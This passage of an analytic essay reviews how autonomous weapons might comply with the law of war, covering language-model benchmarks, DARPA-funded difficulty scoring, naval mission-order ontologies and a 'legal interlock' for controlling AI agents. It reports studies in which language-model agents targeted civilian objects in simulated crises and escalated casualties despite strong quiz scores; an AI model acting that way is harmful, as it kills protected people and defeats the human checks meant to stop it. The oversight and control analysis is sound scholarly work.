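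Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a machine need not understand the law as long as it complies with it. Schieman is partly sympathetic, but objects that a machine trained only on lawful attacks might learn something that merely resembles the ban on targeting civilians. It could treat the ban as one consideration among several, and nobody would know until an unusual case arose. That is a good argument against a weapon that learns everything from examples. It applies less to Arkin's and Kwik's designs because they state their prohibitions explicitly. But an explicit ban on attacking civilians protects a person only if the software recognises that person as a civilian.

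### What language models change

Schieman wrote around the time ChatGPT was released. Language models have since become much better at interpreting words in context and recalling rules that nobody has mentioned, the abilities that machines lack according to the second and third objections.

Language models are good at answering questions about the wording of the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 519 multiple-choice questions based on US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Language models drafted the questions and people checked them. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4 per cent, and the worst averaged 81.1 per cent. Models did well on weapons control status and positive identification, and worse on questions that required weighing competing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty.

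Even the questions on proportionality can be easier than they sound. One describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage, and asks what limits it. The correct answer restates the law, which says that the harm must not be excessive and the attackers must take feasible precautions. A model can therefore get full marks without judging whether 15 deaths are excessive. Johns and colleagues warn against treating high scores as evidence that a model is ready for autonomous use.

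*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models recommend what to do in 136 anonymous scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Some scenarios involve human shields, cultural sites or military targets beside protected buildings. In the table, "compliance" is the share of decisions that obeyed the applicable legal rules, and "rules identified" is the share of those rules that the model mentioned.

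| Model | Scenarios refused | Rules identified | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, more than any other type. The best models mostly made subtle errors in judging proportionality, while the small ones often authorised strikes on hospitals with no reference to hospitals' legal protection. A drone that loses its radio link would have to rely on a small model, because it could not carry a larger one. When Li and colleagues compressed the small models to save memory, compliance fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent.

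The scores are weaker evidence on the second objection than they seem. Three military lawyers turned vague principles such as proportionality into checklists, and three language models, all of which were also being tested, used the checklists to grade the answers. A score of 92 per cent therefore means that a model usually agreed with those lawyers' interpretation, as the grading models applied it. That is impressive, and it suggests that a language model could apply a government's own interpretation to many cases that nobody listed, though the government would still have to choose that interpretation.

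On the third objection, it is encouraging that the best model identified nine in ten of the applicable rules without anyone pointing them out, which a fixed list of constraints cannot do. But the quality of its tactical decisions was lower in cities (0.80), where more considerations interact, than in open country (0.94).

Models can also answer questions about a rule correctly and still break it over a longer task. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act as agents in 90 simulated crises lasting many turns. All three targeted civilian objects, in 16.7 to 66.7 per cent of runs depending on the model, even though GPT-4o was one of the two top scorers on the multiple-choice questions. The average simulated civilian casualty value of their chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, a change that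 a test of single answers would have missed. Drinkall tested general-purpose models, not versions adapted for military use, and developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so current ones may do considerably better.

Johns and colleagues suggest using a separate checker to review another system's output for breaches of doctrine and refer doubtful cases to a person. Like Arkin's governor, a language model in that role could object to an attack but not order one. It might detect that the unmarked car is carrying a wounded man, but its false alarms would cause delays or missed targets. The danger is that staff would come to treat a lack of objections as legal approval.

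### Measuring how hard a situation is

A compliance score means little unless testers know how hard the test was, because a drone that complies with the law in an empty desert may fail to do so in a town. In December 2024, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV (DARPA, 2024). The programme, which does not build weapons, aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a machine is to handle it.

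In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, including engineers from Lockheed Martin, reuse the example of the convoy between the hospital and the flats. They break the claim that a weapon acts ethically into claims small enough to check in a simulation. For each of five principles, such as responsibility, the weapon gets a number: 0 if its proposed use is illegal, 1 if a military lawyer considers it minimally legal, and more if it does better. Letters can record conduct beyond what the law requires, such as accepting extra burdens to spare civilians. The method is still under development, and the paper reports no scores. CoVar, another contractor, represents scenarios and commander's intent as graphs of linked facts, according to its simulation partner Duality AI.

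The latest published results are in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). The paper credits DARPA without naming ASIMOV, but the team includes Kitware and Duality, which Duality AI (2025) says are working together on ASIMOV. The team tested a simulated drone that searches for targets such as mobile radars. The 215 test configurations varied the direction of approach, how well the targets were hidden, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were.

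The drone was good at recognising military and civilian objects, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets for attack when bystanders were near, even in configurations with a low difficulty score. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present. The failure is not very surprising, because the conditions they list for engaging a target cover how confidently and consistently the drone has recognised it, but not bystanders. The result is still useful, because the drone would have passed a test that measured only recognition and mission success.

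Each factor in a scenario gets a difficulty rating, and the scenario's difficulty score is the lowest of these ratings. In a sample table for spotting vehicles, the thickest fog rates 100 and the absence of rain rates 10, so a dry day with thick fog scores 10. Diller and colleagues chose the minimum so that a success never earns too much credit, but a drone that fails in those conditions will appear to have failed an easy test.

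Failing a check can also raise the readiness score. In the worked example, a drone that passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80 scores 30, the lowest of the three. If it fails the easiest check, it scores 50, because only the checks it passed count. A separate confidence figure falls from 100 to about 67 per cent, but a buyer who looks only at the score would prefer the drone that failed a check.

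Much of what the sample table counts as ethical difficulty is difficulty in seeing, caused by rain, fog, altitude or the time of day. These conditions matter because a drone has to see civilians to spare them. But the cemetery was not hard to see, and the hard question about the taxi was whether destroying the convoy justified killing the taxi's passengers. Diller and colleagues let users adjust the tables that define difficulty, so two armies could run the same drone through the same simulations and certify it for different places.

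## Mission orders that people and machines can both read

Arkin's ethical governor gives a machine part of the judgment about whether an attack is lawful. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School want to leave that judgment with people. They think a robot should receive orders much as a ship does, from an officer who understands them and answers for the result. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report funded by the weapons maker Raytheon, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) ask, "Can qualified robots correctly follow human orders?" They consider an order good if an officer can read it and say either "I approve this" or "my own crew could do this". If the officer cannot understand the order, it probably needs rewriting anyway.

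### A ship's hierarchy in software

The school's robots use the Rational Behavior Model, a software design from the 1990s that copies the hierarchy of a crewed vessel. Execution software works the rudder, motors and sensors, as junior crew members would. Tactical software does the watch officers' job of combining those actions into tasks such as searching an area. Strategic software chooses the next task, as the commanding officer would. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) puts most ethical decisions at this top level.

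The top level has become simpler over time. Phoenix, the school's first robot submarine, used a program that reasoned from general rules and facts. It worked at sea in the 1990s, but the team later realised that nobody can, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used a fixed plan in which each goal led to one next goal if it succeeded and another if it failed. They could then check every possible sequence of outcomes to confirm that the mission did what they intended. The sea trials did not test ethical constraints, the part that matters most for an armed robot, because neither submarine's software contained any.

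The team later added a third outcome, called "constraint" or "exception", for a robot that is about to break one of its limits. According to *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017), this outcome can mean that continuing would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the robot cannot tell whether it has succeeded. A robot that finds a hospital ship where it expected a warship should leave it alone, while one that has run out of time may only need a new deadline. But the robot takes the same next step in both cases unless the drafter splits the goal into smaller ones.

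A plan of this kind is easy to inspect. Ten goals with three outcomes each have 30 branches, which an officer can read in a few minutes. If every branch led to another goal, the branches could combine into 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, which are too many for an officer to rehearse but which a computer can run through quickly. A loop, such as "keep tracking until something changes", can go on forever, so the designers restricted loops at first and later allowed them if the drafter set a time limit.

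### An order to defend a merchant ship

The project has four naval scenarios. In the two simpler ones, a robot helps recover a sailor who has fallen overboard or tracks a drifting lifeboat beyond the horizon. The other two involve lethal force. In one, pirates attack a merchant ship, and in the other, an enemy tries to trick armed robots into sinking a hospital ship.

The pirate mission begins with a short order, "Defend the Merchant!" The commander's ship is far away, so a robot has to overtake the pirates' small boats and stop them from capturing the merchant ship. Brutzman and McGhee (2019), in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*, break the order into numbered goals. The main ones are:

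| Goal | What the robot does | Limit or human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Track the merchant ship | Follows beyond the range of small arms and sends reports | People can order it to escalate |
| Identify the boats | Photographs them and classifies each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown | People must confirm the classifications before they authorise lethal force |
| Warn the pirates | Uses a loudspeaker, lights, siren, smoke and radio | Somebody must decide whether to begin, since a warning may provoke the pirates |
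| Fire a warning shot | Fires without aiming to hit | Optional, and requires authority for lethal force |
| Counterattack | Shoots to disable or kill, in order of priority | Authority for lethal force must still be in effect, and people may interrupt |

Other goals cover low fuel, lost contact and the robot's return. If ammunition runs low, somebody has to choose between holding some in reserve and fighting to the finish.

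The drafter then writes each goal in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured text format. Each entry contains the goal's type, its constraints and the next goal for each outcome. Other programs can translate the file into the programming languages that different robots use. A first check confirms that the file is well formed, for example that a depth is a number and every goal type is on the permitted list.

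The list's twelve types fit the pirate mission imperfectly. In the diagram, the warning shot is classed as an "attack", which *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) defines as closing with an enemy to destroy it. An officer will understand the goal from the title "Fire Warning Shot", but a program that relies on the type alone will misinterpret it. Identifying the boats comes under a type meant for collecting chemical, biological or nuclear samples. Brutzman and colleagues call that wording awkward and want more types.

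A default rule in the diagrams could cause worse trouble. If the drafter names no next goal for a failure, the robot continues as it would after a success. For example, if the drafter forgets to state what happens when nobody confirms who is in the boats, the robot moves on towards the warnings as though somebody had. It still needs separate authority to attack, so this mistake alone would not start a battle. But the commander who grants that authority may assume that a colleague has checked who is in the boats. A safer default would be to stop and request instructions.

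### Checking the order for contradictions

The next check uses an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. The Mission Execution Ontology contains missions, goals, constraints, vehicles and a few related concepts. Software converts the order into short statements that each link two of these. In simplified form, three statements from the pirate mission would be:

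- The mission starts with launching the robot.
- The counterattack has the constraint "lethal force is still authorised".
- If identification succeeds, the decision about warnings comes next.

A program called a reasoner checks the statements against the ontology's rules. A mission must start with exactly one goal, and each outcome of a goal can have at most one successor. A constraint on the whole mission also applies to every goal in it. The vehicle must be able to carry out every goal and recognise when it is about to break any constraint. A robot without a camera should fail the check for the pirate mission because it cannot photograph the boats.

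This last kind of check is harder to automate than it sounds. Brutzman's 2020 slides mark both vehicle rules as impossible to express in description logic, the branch of logic behind the ontology, so some other program has to apply them.

The team wrote the ontology in the Web Ontology Language, which also has two features that suit an encyclopedia better than a military order. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledged both in 2022. One is that the language treats missing information as unknown rather than absent. If the drafter forgets to name the mission's first goal, the reasoner can infer that one exists and report no error. If a rule required every attack to have an authorising officer and the drafter left the name blank, the reasoner could likewise infer that such an officer exists.

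The language also allows one thing to have two names. Suppose one staff officer writes that the robot should request guidance if identification fails, and another writes that it should keep tracking. Because the rule permits only one successor, the reasoner may conclude that these are the same goal instead of reporting a contradiction, unless somebody has declared them to be different. The disagreement between the two officers would then disappear from the record. The team was exploring another standard, SHACL, to avoid these problems.

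Searching the finished order is a more promising way to find missing authorisation. A checker could delete every branch on which a person authorises lethal force, then test whether any remaining path reaches the counterattack. If one does, the order lets the robot attack without permission. This requires only a map of the branches, not moral reasoning or a list of all 59,049 sequences. Brutzman's queries of the pirate mission only listed its goals and branches, but that list contains most of what such a checker would need.

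### What the tests covered

By the 2020 report, the team had simulated the sailor-overboard mission with a person interacting with the program. They ran it in two programming languages, which suggests that the method does not depend on one robot's software. They had also written all four missions in the command language and laid them out in the school's simulator.

Brutzman and colleagues conclude that people can keep control of robots over long distances and periods, even when an enemy disrupts communications. The tests support a narrower claim, that officers can write such missions in a form that software can read and partly check. The report lists three tasks still to be done: demonstrating ethical validation for all the missions, automatically testing every choice, and experimenting with robots in the field.

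In the hospital ship scenario, an enemy secretly attaches transmitters to the ship so that it gives off a warship's signals. In one version of the mission, armed robots react to the signals and attack the ship. In the other, they identify the source and request human permission to attack. A person refuses, and the defenders go looking for the intruders. The comparison is a good argument for the extra step, but the designers wrote both endings and did not test whether a real watch officer, facing the same false signals and under pressure to answer quickly, would refuse.

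The formal checks also cover identification less than any other part of the mission. Brutzman and colleagues leave the conditions for a goal's success or failure outside the model, in text and diagrams for developers and commanders. They also assume that the robot can recognise when it is about to break a constraint. They oppose using machine learning to follow the rules of engagement, but accept that it may help to identify ships. An order could therefore pass every logical check and still lead to an attack on a fishing boat that a classifier had mislabelled as a pirate.

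To deal with this, the team proposes qualifying robots as the navy qualifies sailors, with a record of the tests each version of the hardware and software has passed. The four scenarios would correspond to four levels of qualification, from lifesaving close to the ship to lethal force against a deceptive enemy. The tests would include attempts to provoke the robot into breaking its constraints. They would provide evidence about the robot itself, which checking its orders cannot provide.

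### Battle Management Language and C2SIM

Armies reached a similar idea through training. Staff wrote orders in ordinary prose, and operators then had to re-enter them by hand for the simulated units in an exercise. In the early 2000s, US Army researchers began work on Battle Management Language, a way of writing an order once so that people, simulations and eventually robots could all use it. It breaks an order into who, what, where, when and why. An invented order for a robot team might look like this:

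| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Who | Robot team 2 |
| What | Reconnoitre |
| Where | The bridge and the road within 500 metres of it |
| When | Start at 05:00, finish by 06:00 |
| Why | To enable 1st Company's crossing |

The words in an order come from a controlled list, and a grammar determines which parts the order must have. Software can reject an order without a location, or warn that two tasks need the same robots at the same time. Reports use a matching format, so headquarters can compare what happened with what it ordered.

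The "why" typically links a task to another task or to an effect the commander wants. If 1st Company cancels its crossing, software can find every task that existed only to support the crossing and flag them for a commander. In the earlier case of the bridge and the convoy, software could have used a recorded reason to prompt a review of the strike once the convoy turned back. But it would still need a rule about whether to suspend the task or only warn someone.

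The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization, an international standards body, approved a coalition version of the language in 2014 and its successor, C2SIM, in 2020. C2SIM combines the language for orders and reports with a format for describing the forces and their starting positions. Like the naval project, it is based on an ontology.

NATO research groups have used these languages to connect several countries' command systems and simulators. Staff could send an order from their own national system to another country's simulated units and receive reports back. In Germany, researchers at the Fraunhofer institute FKIE used Battle Management Language to give reconnaissance orders to a team of real ground robots and a small drone, so an operator didn't have to drive each robot separately.

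These trials mainly tested whether different systems could exchange orders and act on them, which is difficult in coalitions. They offer little evidence about decisions to fire. A valid order can also conflict with a national caveat. For example, a British headquarters could order a German robot to do a task that Germany forbids, and the format alone would not reveal the conflict. Germany would have to add its caveat as a constraint or check the order before the robot acted.

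### Purpose and departures from the plan

The "why" of a single task is narrower than commander's intent, which covers a whole operation. Michael Hieb and Ulrich Schade, who helped develop a grammar for Battle Management Language, tried to extend it to cover intent. They followed US Army doctrine, which divides intent into a broad purpose, key tasks and an end state. The end state is the easiest of these to formalise, because a drafter can write it as facts to check, such as "1st Company is across the river and the bridge is intact". Software can then detect when units have finished all their tasks without achieving what the commander wanted.

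It is much harder to write down how a subordinate should use the purpose when the plan fails. Suppose the only way to get the company across by nine is to shell a village on the far bank. A machine cannot work out from the end state whether the commander would rather be late. A human subordinate draws on training, earlier conversations and some idea of what this commander cares about. A drafter can add "avoid civilian harm" or rank the aims, but these additions only cover conflicts that somebody has foreseen.

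Brutzman and colleagues argue that a commander and robots can have a "Mission Command relationship", the military term for giving subordinates a purpose and letting them decide how to achieve it. Their orders allow this only in part. The tactical software may choose a search pattern or a route, but the strategic software takes the next goal from the plan. If the robot sinks a pirate boat and leaves several men in the water, the counterattack diagram has no goal for rescuing them, although the same project includes a mission for tracking a lifeboat. If the other pirates retreat, the plan sends the robot back to following the merchant ship. A naval officer would know that the men in the water needed help even if the order didn't say so.

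The "constraint" outcome does let the robot leave the plan, either by abandoning a goal for another that the drafter has listed or by halting to await orders. Halting is usually harmless during a search, but it could leave the crew without protection while pirates are firing on the merchant ship. The drafter has to decide in advance which goals the robot may safely abandon and what it should do if nobody answers its request for guidance.

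Language models could help because they can read a stated purpose and suggest an action that nobody listed. A planner could use one before the mission to look for missing goals, such as the rescue, and add them to the order for an officer to approve. If the robot instead used a language model to invent new goals at sea, the naval method would lose its main advantage, which is that an officer has read every branch beforehand.

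### Several authors, one responsible officer

These formats can represent some kinds of collective decision quite well. For example, a drafter can apply a concurrence rule by placing two permission goals before an attack, one for the task force commander and one for an ally's representative. If either refuses, the mission follows another branch. Digital signatures, which Brutzman and colleagues also recommend, can show who sent an order and whether anyone has altered it.

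The Mission Execution Ontology has no concepts for a goal's author, an objection or the reason for a constraint. Engineers could add all of these, much as Battle Management Language includes a "why", and they might help an officer who has to amend the order later. But the robot could do little with a note that two of the order's three authors opposed the counterattack. Somebody would have to turn the objection into something the robot can act on, such as an extra permission or a smaller area.

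Brutzman and colleagues, the naval team, assume that people have already resolved any competing ethical priorities in the mission plan before the order reaches the robot. In the 2017 position paper, they also want a single person to bear legal and moral responsibility for a correct and ethical order. This gives investigators somebody to question and encourages that person to read the order carefully. But that officer, like the operator who signs for Arkin's governor, depends on other people's choices, such as a lawyer's constraint, an ally's caveat and an engineer's definition of "attack".

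## Authority granted in advance and enforced during the mission

An officer who signs one of the naval team's mission orders decides in advance what a robot may do when nobody can reach it. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, asks what commanders must do beforehand to be morally and legally responsible for the result. Devitt proposes an advance control directive, which would record what an autonomous system may do while its commander cannot intervene. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want or refuse if they became unable to decide.

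### Rehearsal at a speed people can follow

Some machines act too fast for people to follow, and others do so little for so long that people stop paying attention. Devitt proposes that commanders rehearse with both kinds in simulation, at a speed that suits the commanders. For example, if a system that shoots down incoming drones takes half a second to make each decision, running the simulation sixty times slower gives a commander 30 seconds to look at what the sensors showed before the system fired. A simulation of a 60-day underwater patrol could take two hours, mostly by skipping the days when nothing happened.

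The commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists, decision scientists and people with operational experience to run scenarios, vary the conditions and decide what should trigger each action. Devitt describes a wargaming tool, still in development, that can delay messages and make sensor readings less accurate. Rehearsing with bad data matters because subordinates who receive it may carry out orders that no longer match the commander's intent.

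The signed directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions the commander authorises, the law that applies, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also specify which behaviour the manufacturer is accountable for, which behaviour the commander is accountable for, and what records the machine must keep.

Devitt wants commanders to take responsibility for inaction as well. One example is whether an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat with civilians on board should help them, even though helping would reveal its position. The naval team's pirate mission left a similar question open because its counterattack had no goal for rescuing men from the water. Rehearsing the mission in simulation might have exposed that gap if someone had sunk a boat and asked what should happen to the crew.

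### A patient and a commander

Devitt cites evidence that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, although they have helped some people with dementia and some elderly patients in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. A patient's condition can change quickly, and few conversations cover all the combinations of illness and treatment that might arise. Devitt thinks armed forces should take this evidence seriously, but argues that they can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it will not change its mind about the agreement.

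The first part of the reply is stronger. Planners can probably foresee most of what a robot will encounter while searching a collapsed mine for survivors, which is one of Devitt's less controversial examples. A machine that will not deviate from the commander's decision is an advantage only while that decision remains right. Patients who can still make decisions can withdraw a directive at any time, but a commander's withdrawal takes effect only if the message reaches the machine.

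Consent is a bigger difference. The directive has force because a patient has the right to accept or refuse treatment of her own body, whereas a commander authorises harm to other people, who have not consented. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders do not put themselves at risk by signing, and answers that they risk legal liability and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. These risks may make commanders careful, but they don't replace the missing consent. The authority to attack has to come from the law of armed conflict and the chain of command, and preparation cannot make an unlawful attack lawful.

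Medical directives also began mainly as a way to refuse treatment, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, and doctors and relatives are present to interpret them. The nearest military equivalent would be a list of things a weapon must never do, with somebody present to apply it. A directive that permits attacks when nobody is present to interpret it must be worded much more carefully.

The way people prepare a medical directive carries over best to the military case. A medical directive has more legal weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them with doctors over time than if it rests on a single conversation. Devitt argues that a commander likewise cannot bear full moral responsibility for a decision after receiving only partial information, chosen to suit somebody's agenda. An investigator could check who briefed the commander, what the simulations left out and which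 failures the commander saw.

Many people contribute to a directive, but Devitt wants specific commanders to answer for it. Senior commanders would need to understand its main decision points, and the officer who signs it would need to know the machine intimately. Devitt also warns against relying too much on detailed plans, noting that one nearly led British forces to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War. Commanders there could still change the plan, whereas a machine that is out of contact can choose only among the options in its directive.

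### Pairing an order with rules

A signed directive does not by itself stop a machine from violating it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to enforce such directives. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, is a general design for controlling AI agents in companies, governments and armed forces. Most of the team work for a company that has applied for patents on the architecture, so they have a commercial interest in its adoption.

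In the military version, a defence organisation registers each autonomous system and records the officer accountable for it. A planner then writes the mission order in the usual format and attaches rules to its paragraphs. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the machine must give. When the responsible officer approves the plan, a digital signature binds the text and rules together.

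A coded rule does not have to mean the same thing as the paragraph it accompanies. In an example from Blycha and colleagues, an instruction to act "as a good agent" comes with a rule that the software must call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and buy none if nobody answers. The parties have agreed on some conduct that a computer can check, without reducing "good agent" to code.

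This helps with the problem of vague wording. Two allies who disagree about what "near the border" means could keep the phrase and add a rule that this machine must stay within 5 kilometres of the border. They would still have to agree on the distance, but neither would have to accept it as the meaning of "near" in later operations.

A component called the legal interlock compares each proposed act with the rules before the machine carries it out. It can reach one of four verdicts:

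- **Allow:** the machine may act.
- **Deny:** the machine may not act.
- **Escalate:** a named person must decide, either because the rules do not settle the matter or because they require a human decision.
- **Forward:** headquarters must apply the rule, because it depends on information that the machine does not have.

If a person approves an escalated act, the interlock permits only that act. Approval to inspect one vehicle would not cover the vehicle behind it.

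The interlock uses fixed rules to limit what the machine-learning system may do. The same rule always gives the same result on the same input, so an investigator can rerun the decision later. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly says that engineers can trace why an input led to an output in older weapons such as Patriot, because their code is fixed. Machine-learning systems behave less predictably in conditions unlike their training.

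A machine can obey a rule without serving the purpose of the paragraph the rule encodes. To reduce this risk, the drafter can name a person, an AI model or both to check each act against the original wording as well. If an act passes the rule but seems to conflict with the wording, it goes to a responsible person. Blycha and colleagues would also let software learn from that person's past decisions. The software could block an act or request another approval, but it could never permit something the rules deny.

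### Passing authority on

A commander may authorise one machine to direct others. In this design, authority can only stay the same or shrink as it passes down. Suppose a commander lets a coordinating drone attack radars and missile launchers within a 10-kilometre area until 18:00. The coordinating drone may then let a second drone attack launchers in the northern half until 17:00. The second drone cannot let a third attack radars, because it has no permission to do so itself. If A₀ is the set of acts the commander permits, and A₁ and A₂ are the sets the first and second drones receive, then A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂. If the commander withdraws the first drone's authority, the second also loses its own once the message arrives.

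This prevents a machine from passing on powers it lacks, but it does not limit how much a group of machines can do in total. A coordinator with permission for one type of strike could pass that permission to ten drones. Blycha and colleagues therefore add separate rules for the group, including limits on what its members may do together.

A rule about the group's total would presumably get the verdict "forward", which requires a working link to headquarters. Without that link, each machine would again need a fixed share of any limit on expected civilian deaths.

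A swarm also needs a rule for combining its members' readings into one action. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?*, on drone swarms in Ukraine, explains that engineers and commanders choose this rule long before the swarm flies. Under one such rule, a small group attacks only if the target meets every drone's own threshold. If the mission order doesn't mention the rule, the commander may sign it without knowing how the swarm will decide.

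### Approval from several officers and several states

For some classes of attack, the order can require approval from every designated officer. Each officer's system holds one share of a digital credential and releases it only after reaching its own "allow" verdict, and the attack can proceed once the shares are combined. The order could instead set a lower threshold, such as two officers out of three, which would change the rates of wrongful approval and refusal. Because separate organisations run the systems, one compromised component cannot authorise an attack alone.

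An "allow" verdict may come from an officer's system applying conditions that the officer approved a week earlier, without the officer looking at the target. This could be acceptable for shooting down missiles, but it might surprise a commander and a lawyer who thought they had reserved a decision for themselves. To get a fresh human judgment, the drafter has to write the rule so that it escalates the attack to each of them. The attack would then have to wait while either is out of contact.

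Each allied machine would carry its own state's caveats, or limits on its use. Two governments could list these limits in a shared agreement, and both countries' systems would run the same version of the agreement's rules. If a British headquarters then asked a German drone to do something Germany forbids, the drone would reject the request. The order formats used in coalition trials could not provide this safeguard by themselves.

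The design also lets a state keep caveats secret from its allies. Each machine runs its own state's internal rules as well as the shared ones, and the state can prove that internal rules exist without revealing them. Germany's drone could therefore follow an undisclosed caveat, and the British planner would learn of it only when the drone rejected a task, possibly in the middle of an operation.

For most acts, the allies' systems compare their verdicts, and the versions of the agreement they used, afterwards. That works for a disputed payment because a bank can refund it. But if a drone attacks under an outdated version, the comparison can only show whose rules were wrong, not undo the attack. Governments that care about a particular caveat should put the attacks it covers in the class that both sides must approve beforehand.

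### A rescue drone loses its link

Blycha and colleagues illustrate the design with a fictional exercise, Operation ACME VIGIL. A search and rescue drone flies for the defence force of "State A" in the Alps or similar mountains, where planners expect it to lose contact. Its mission plan has four rules that run on dedicated hardware in the drone and two that run at headquarters. The drone's rules might look like this (the wording, and the times in the rest of the example, are invented):

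| Paragraph of the order | Rule the drone checks |
|---|---|
| Search the upper valley | Stay inside the boundary on the map |
| Do not endanger people on the ground | Stay at least 60 metres above the ground |
| Finish before dark | Stop searching at 16:30 |
| Keep headquarters informed | Stop searching after 40 minutes without contact |

Before the drone takes off at 14:00, headquarters sends it the four rules in a signed package, together with the authority to carry out the mission. The hardware then checks every manoeuvre against the rules, whether or not the drone has a communications link.

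**Loss of link.** At 14:20 the drone flies behind a ridge and loses contact. Ten minutes later its camera picks up something red in the snow that may be a climber's jacket, and its control software proposes descending to 30 metres for a closer look. The hardware blocks the descent and logs the block. A human pilot might have gone lower after seeing that nobody else was nearby, but the order made no exception for that case.

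At 14:35 a crewed helicopter needs to use the valley, so the commander withdraws the drone's authority. The message cannot reach the drone, which continues to search under the rules it received at launch.

**Expiry of authority.** The drone's authority to search ends at 15:00, after 40 minutes without contact. The commander had withdrawn permission 25 minutes earlier, while the drone was out of contact, so it kept searching. Without a rule ending its authority after lost contact, it could have continued until 16:30.

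Payment software can stop when its authority runs out, but a drone is still in the air. If the hardware refused every manoeuvre from 15:00 onwards, the drone might crash. The drafter therefore has to choose a route that keeps the drone away from other aircraft and give it separate, longer-lasting permission to climb, fly home and land. The drafter should also decide whether the drone may drop a radio beacon near the red object before flying home.

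At 15:10 the returning drone clears the ridge and reconnects with headquarters. It sends back its records, including the refused descent, and headquarters applies the other two rules to them. One of these might alert a rescue team to any object the drone was not allowed to inspect. In its next package, headquarters informs the drone that the commander has withdrawn its authority, so it cannot resume the search, even though 16:30 is more than an hour away. If the commander had not withdrawn it, headquarters could have sent new authority and turned the drone around.

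The 40-minute limit reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse. If the valley usually blocks the link for half an hour, a 15-minute limit would end almost every search early. A 90-minute limit would rarely interrupt a search, but the drone could remain in the valley with a helicopter for up to an hour and a half after the commander tried to stop it. For an armed drone, the limit also determines how old the commander's information about a target may be when the drone fires, and a family could easily drive into a military compound within 40 minutes.

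### Checking authority outside the model

In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli proposes an external check that resembles the interlock but aborts a high-stakes action if authorisation does not arrive in time. Oktenli wants the check outside the AI model, preferably anchored in hardware, because safeguards inside a model share its blind spots. The system could collect more sensor data or change position on its own, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. Inaction is the default because, in Oktenli's view, an action that finishes before a supervisor can intervene was in practice taken without authority.

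*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a comparable check for civilian AI systems, in which independent parties confirm that the conditions for an action hold before the system takes it. Which actions need this check is left as an open question of judgement. For a military drone, that choice could matter more than how well the check is enforced. If the drafter classes "move closer to the vehicle" as low-stakes, the drone may do it without confirmation, even where moving closer would provoke a fight.

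### When stopping is dangerous

Inaction is a poor default for a drone that protects a convoy, because its authority might expire just as the enemy jams its link and attacks.

Authority can instead shrink in stages. Blycha and colleagues allow for this where ending a system's authority altogether would cause serious loss. For example, the escort drone could lose permission to attack vehicles after 10 minutes without contact, but keep permission to shoot down incoming missiles for an hour and continue sending warnings to the convoy until it runs low on fuel. This would be better than a single cut-off. However, the drafter would have to make several decisions about risk instead of one, and the drone would need to tell a missile from a friendly aircraft without help.

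Requests for human decisions can also come so fast that a person who receives hundreds of them starts approving without reading. Blycha and colleagues would cap the rate of requests and, if a machine exceeded the cap, restrict what it may do or require a second approver. The cap would help reviewers stay attentive, but because a difficult battle produces more unclear cases than a quiet patrol, it could also restrict the machine when its options are most useful. The design records who approved each act, but it cannot ensure that the person thought about the decision.

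### Drafting for cases nobody foresaw

People have to write all these rules and check them for conflicts. An order with 40 rules has 780 pairs that might conflict, and combinations of three or more might conflict too. Software can find some of the contradictions, but people have to decide which rule should take priority. Blycha and colleagues suggest a drafting tool that proposes rules from a library for lawyers to review, and Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to be laborious and later ones to reuse much of it. Reuse would save a lot of time, but a mistake in a frequently reused rule could affect many missions.

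Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that poor drafting can do more harm than it prevents, and that the rules don't limit anything the drafter leaves out. Their example is a business agent that stays within its spending limit and deals only with approved partners, but misleads customers about prices. An armed drone could likewise attack a permitted type of truck, in the permitted area and before the deadline, while the crew was trying to surrender. If no rule mentioned surrender, nothing would trigger an escalation. A person or model judging the attack against the original order might notice the problem, but only if the drone's sensors had picked up signs of surrender.

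The design also includes checks on where information came from and whether anyone has changed it. These checks would catch a forged map, but an authentic map from last year may still show an empty field where there is now a refugee camp.

### What remains untested

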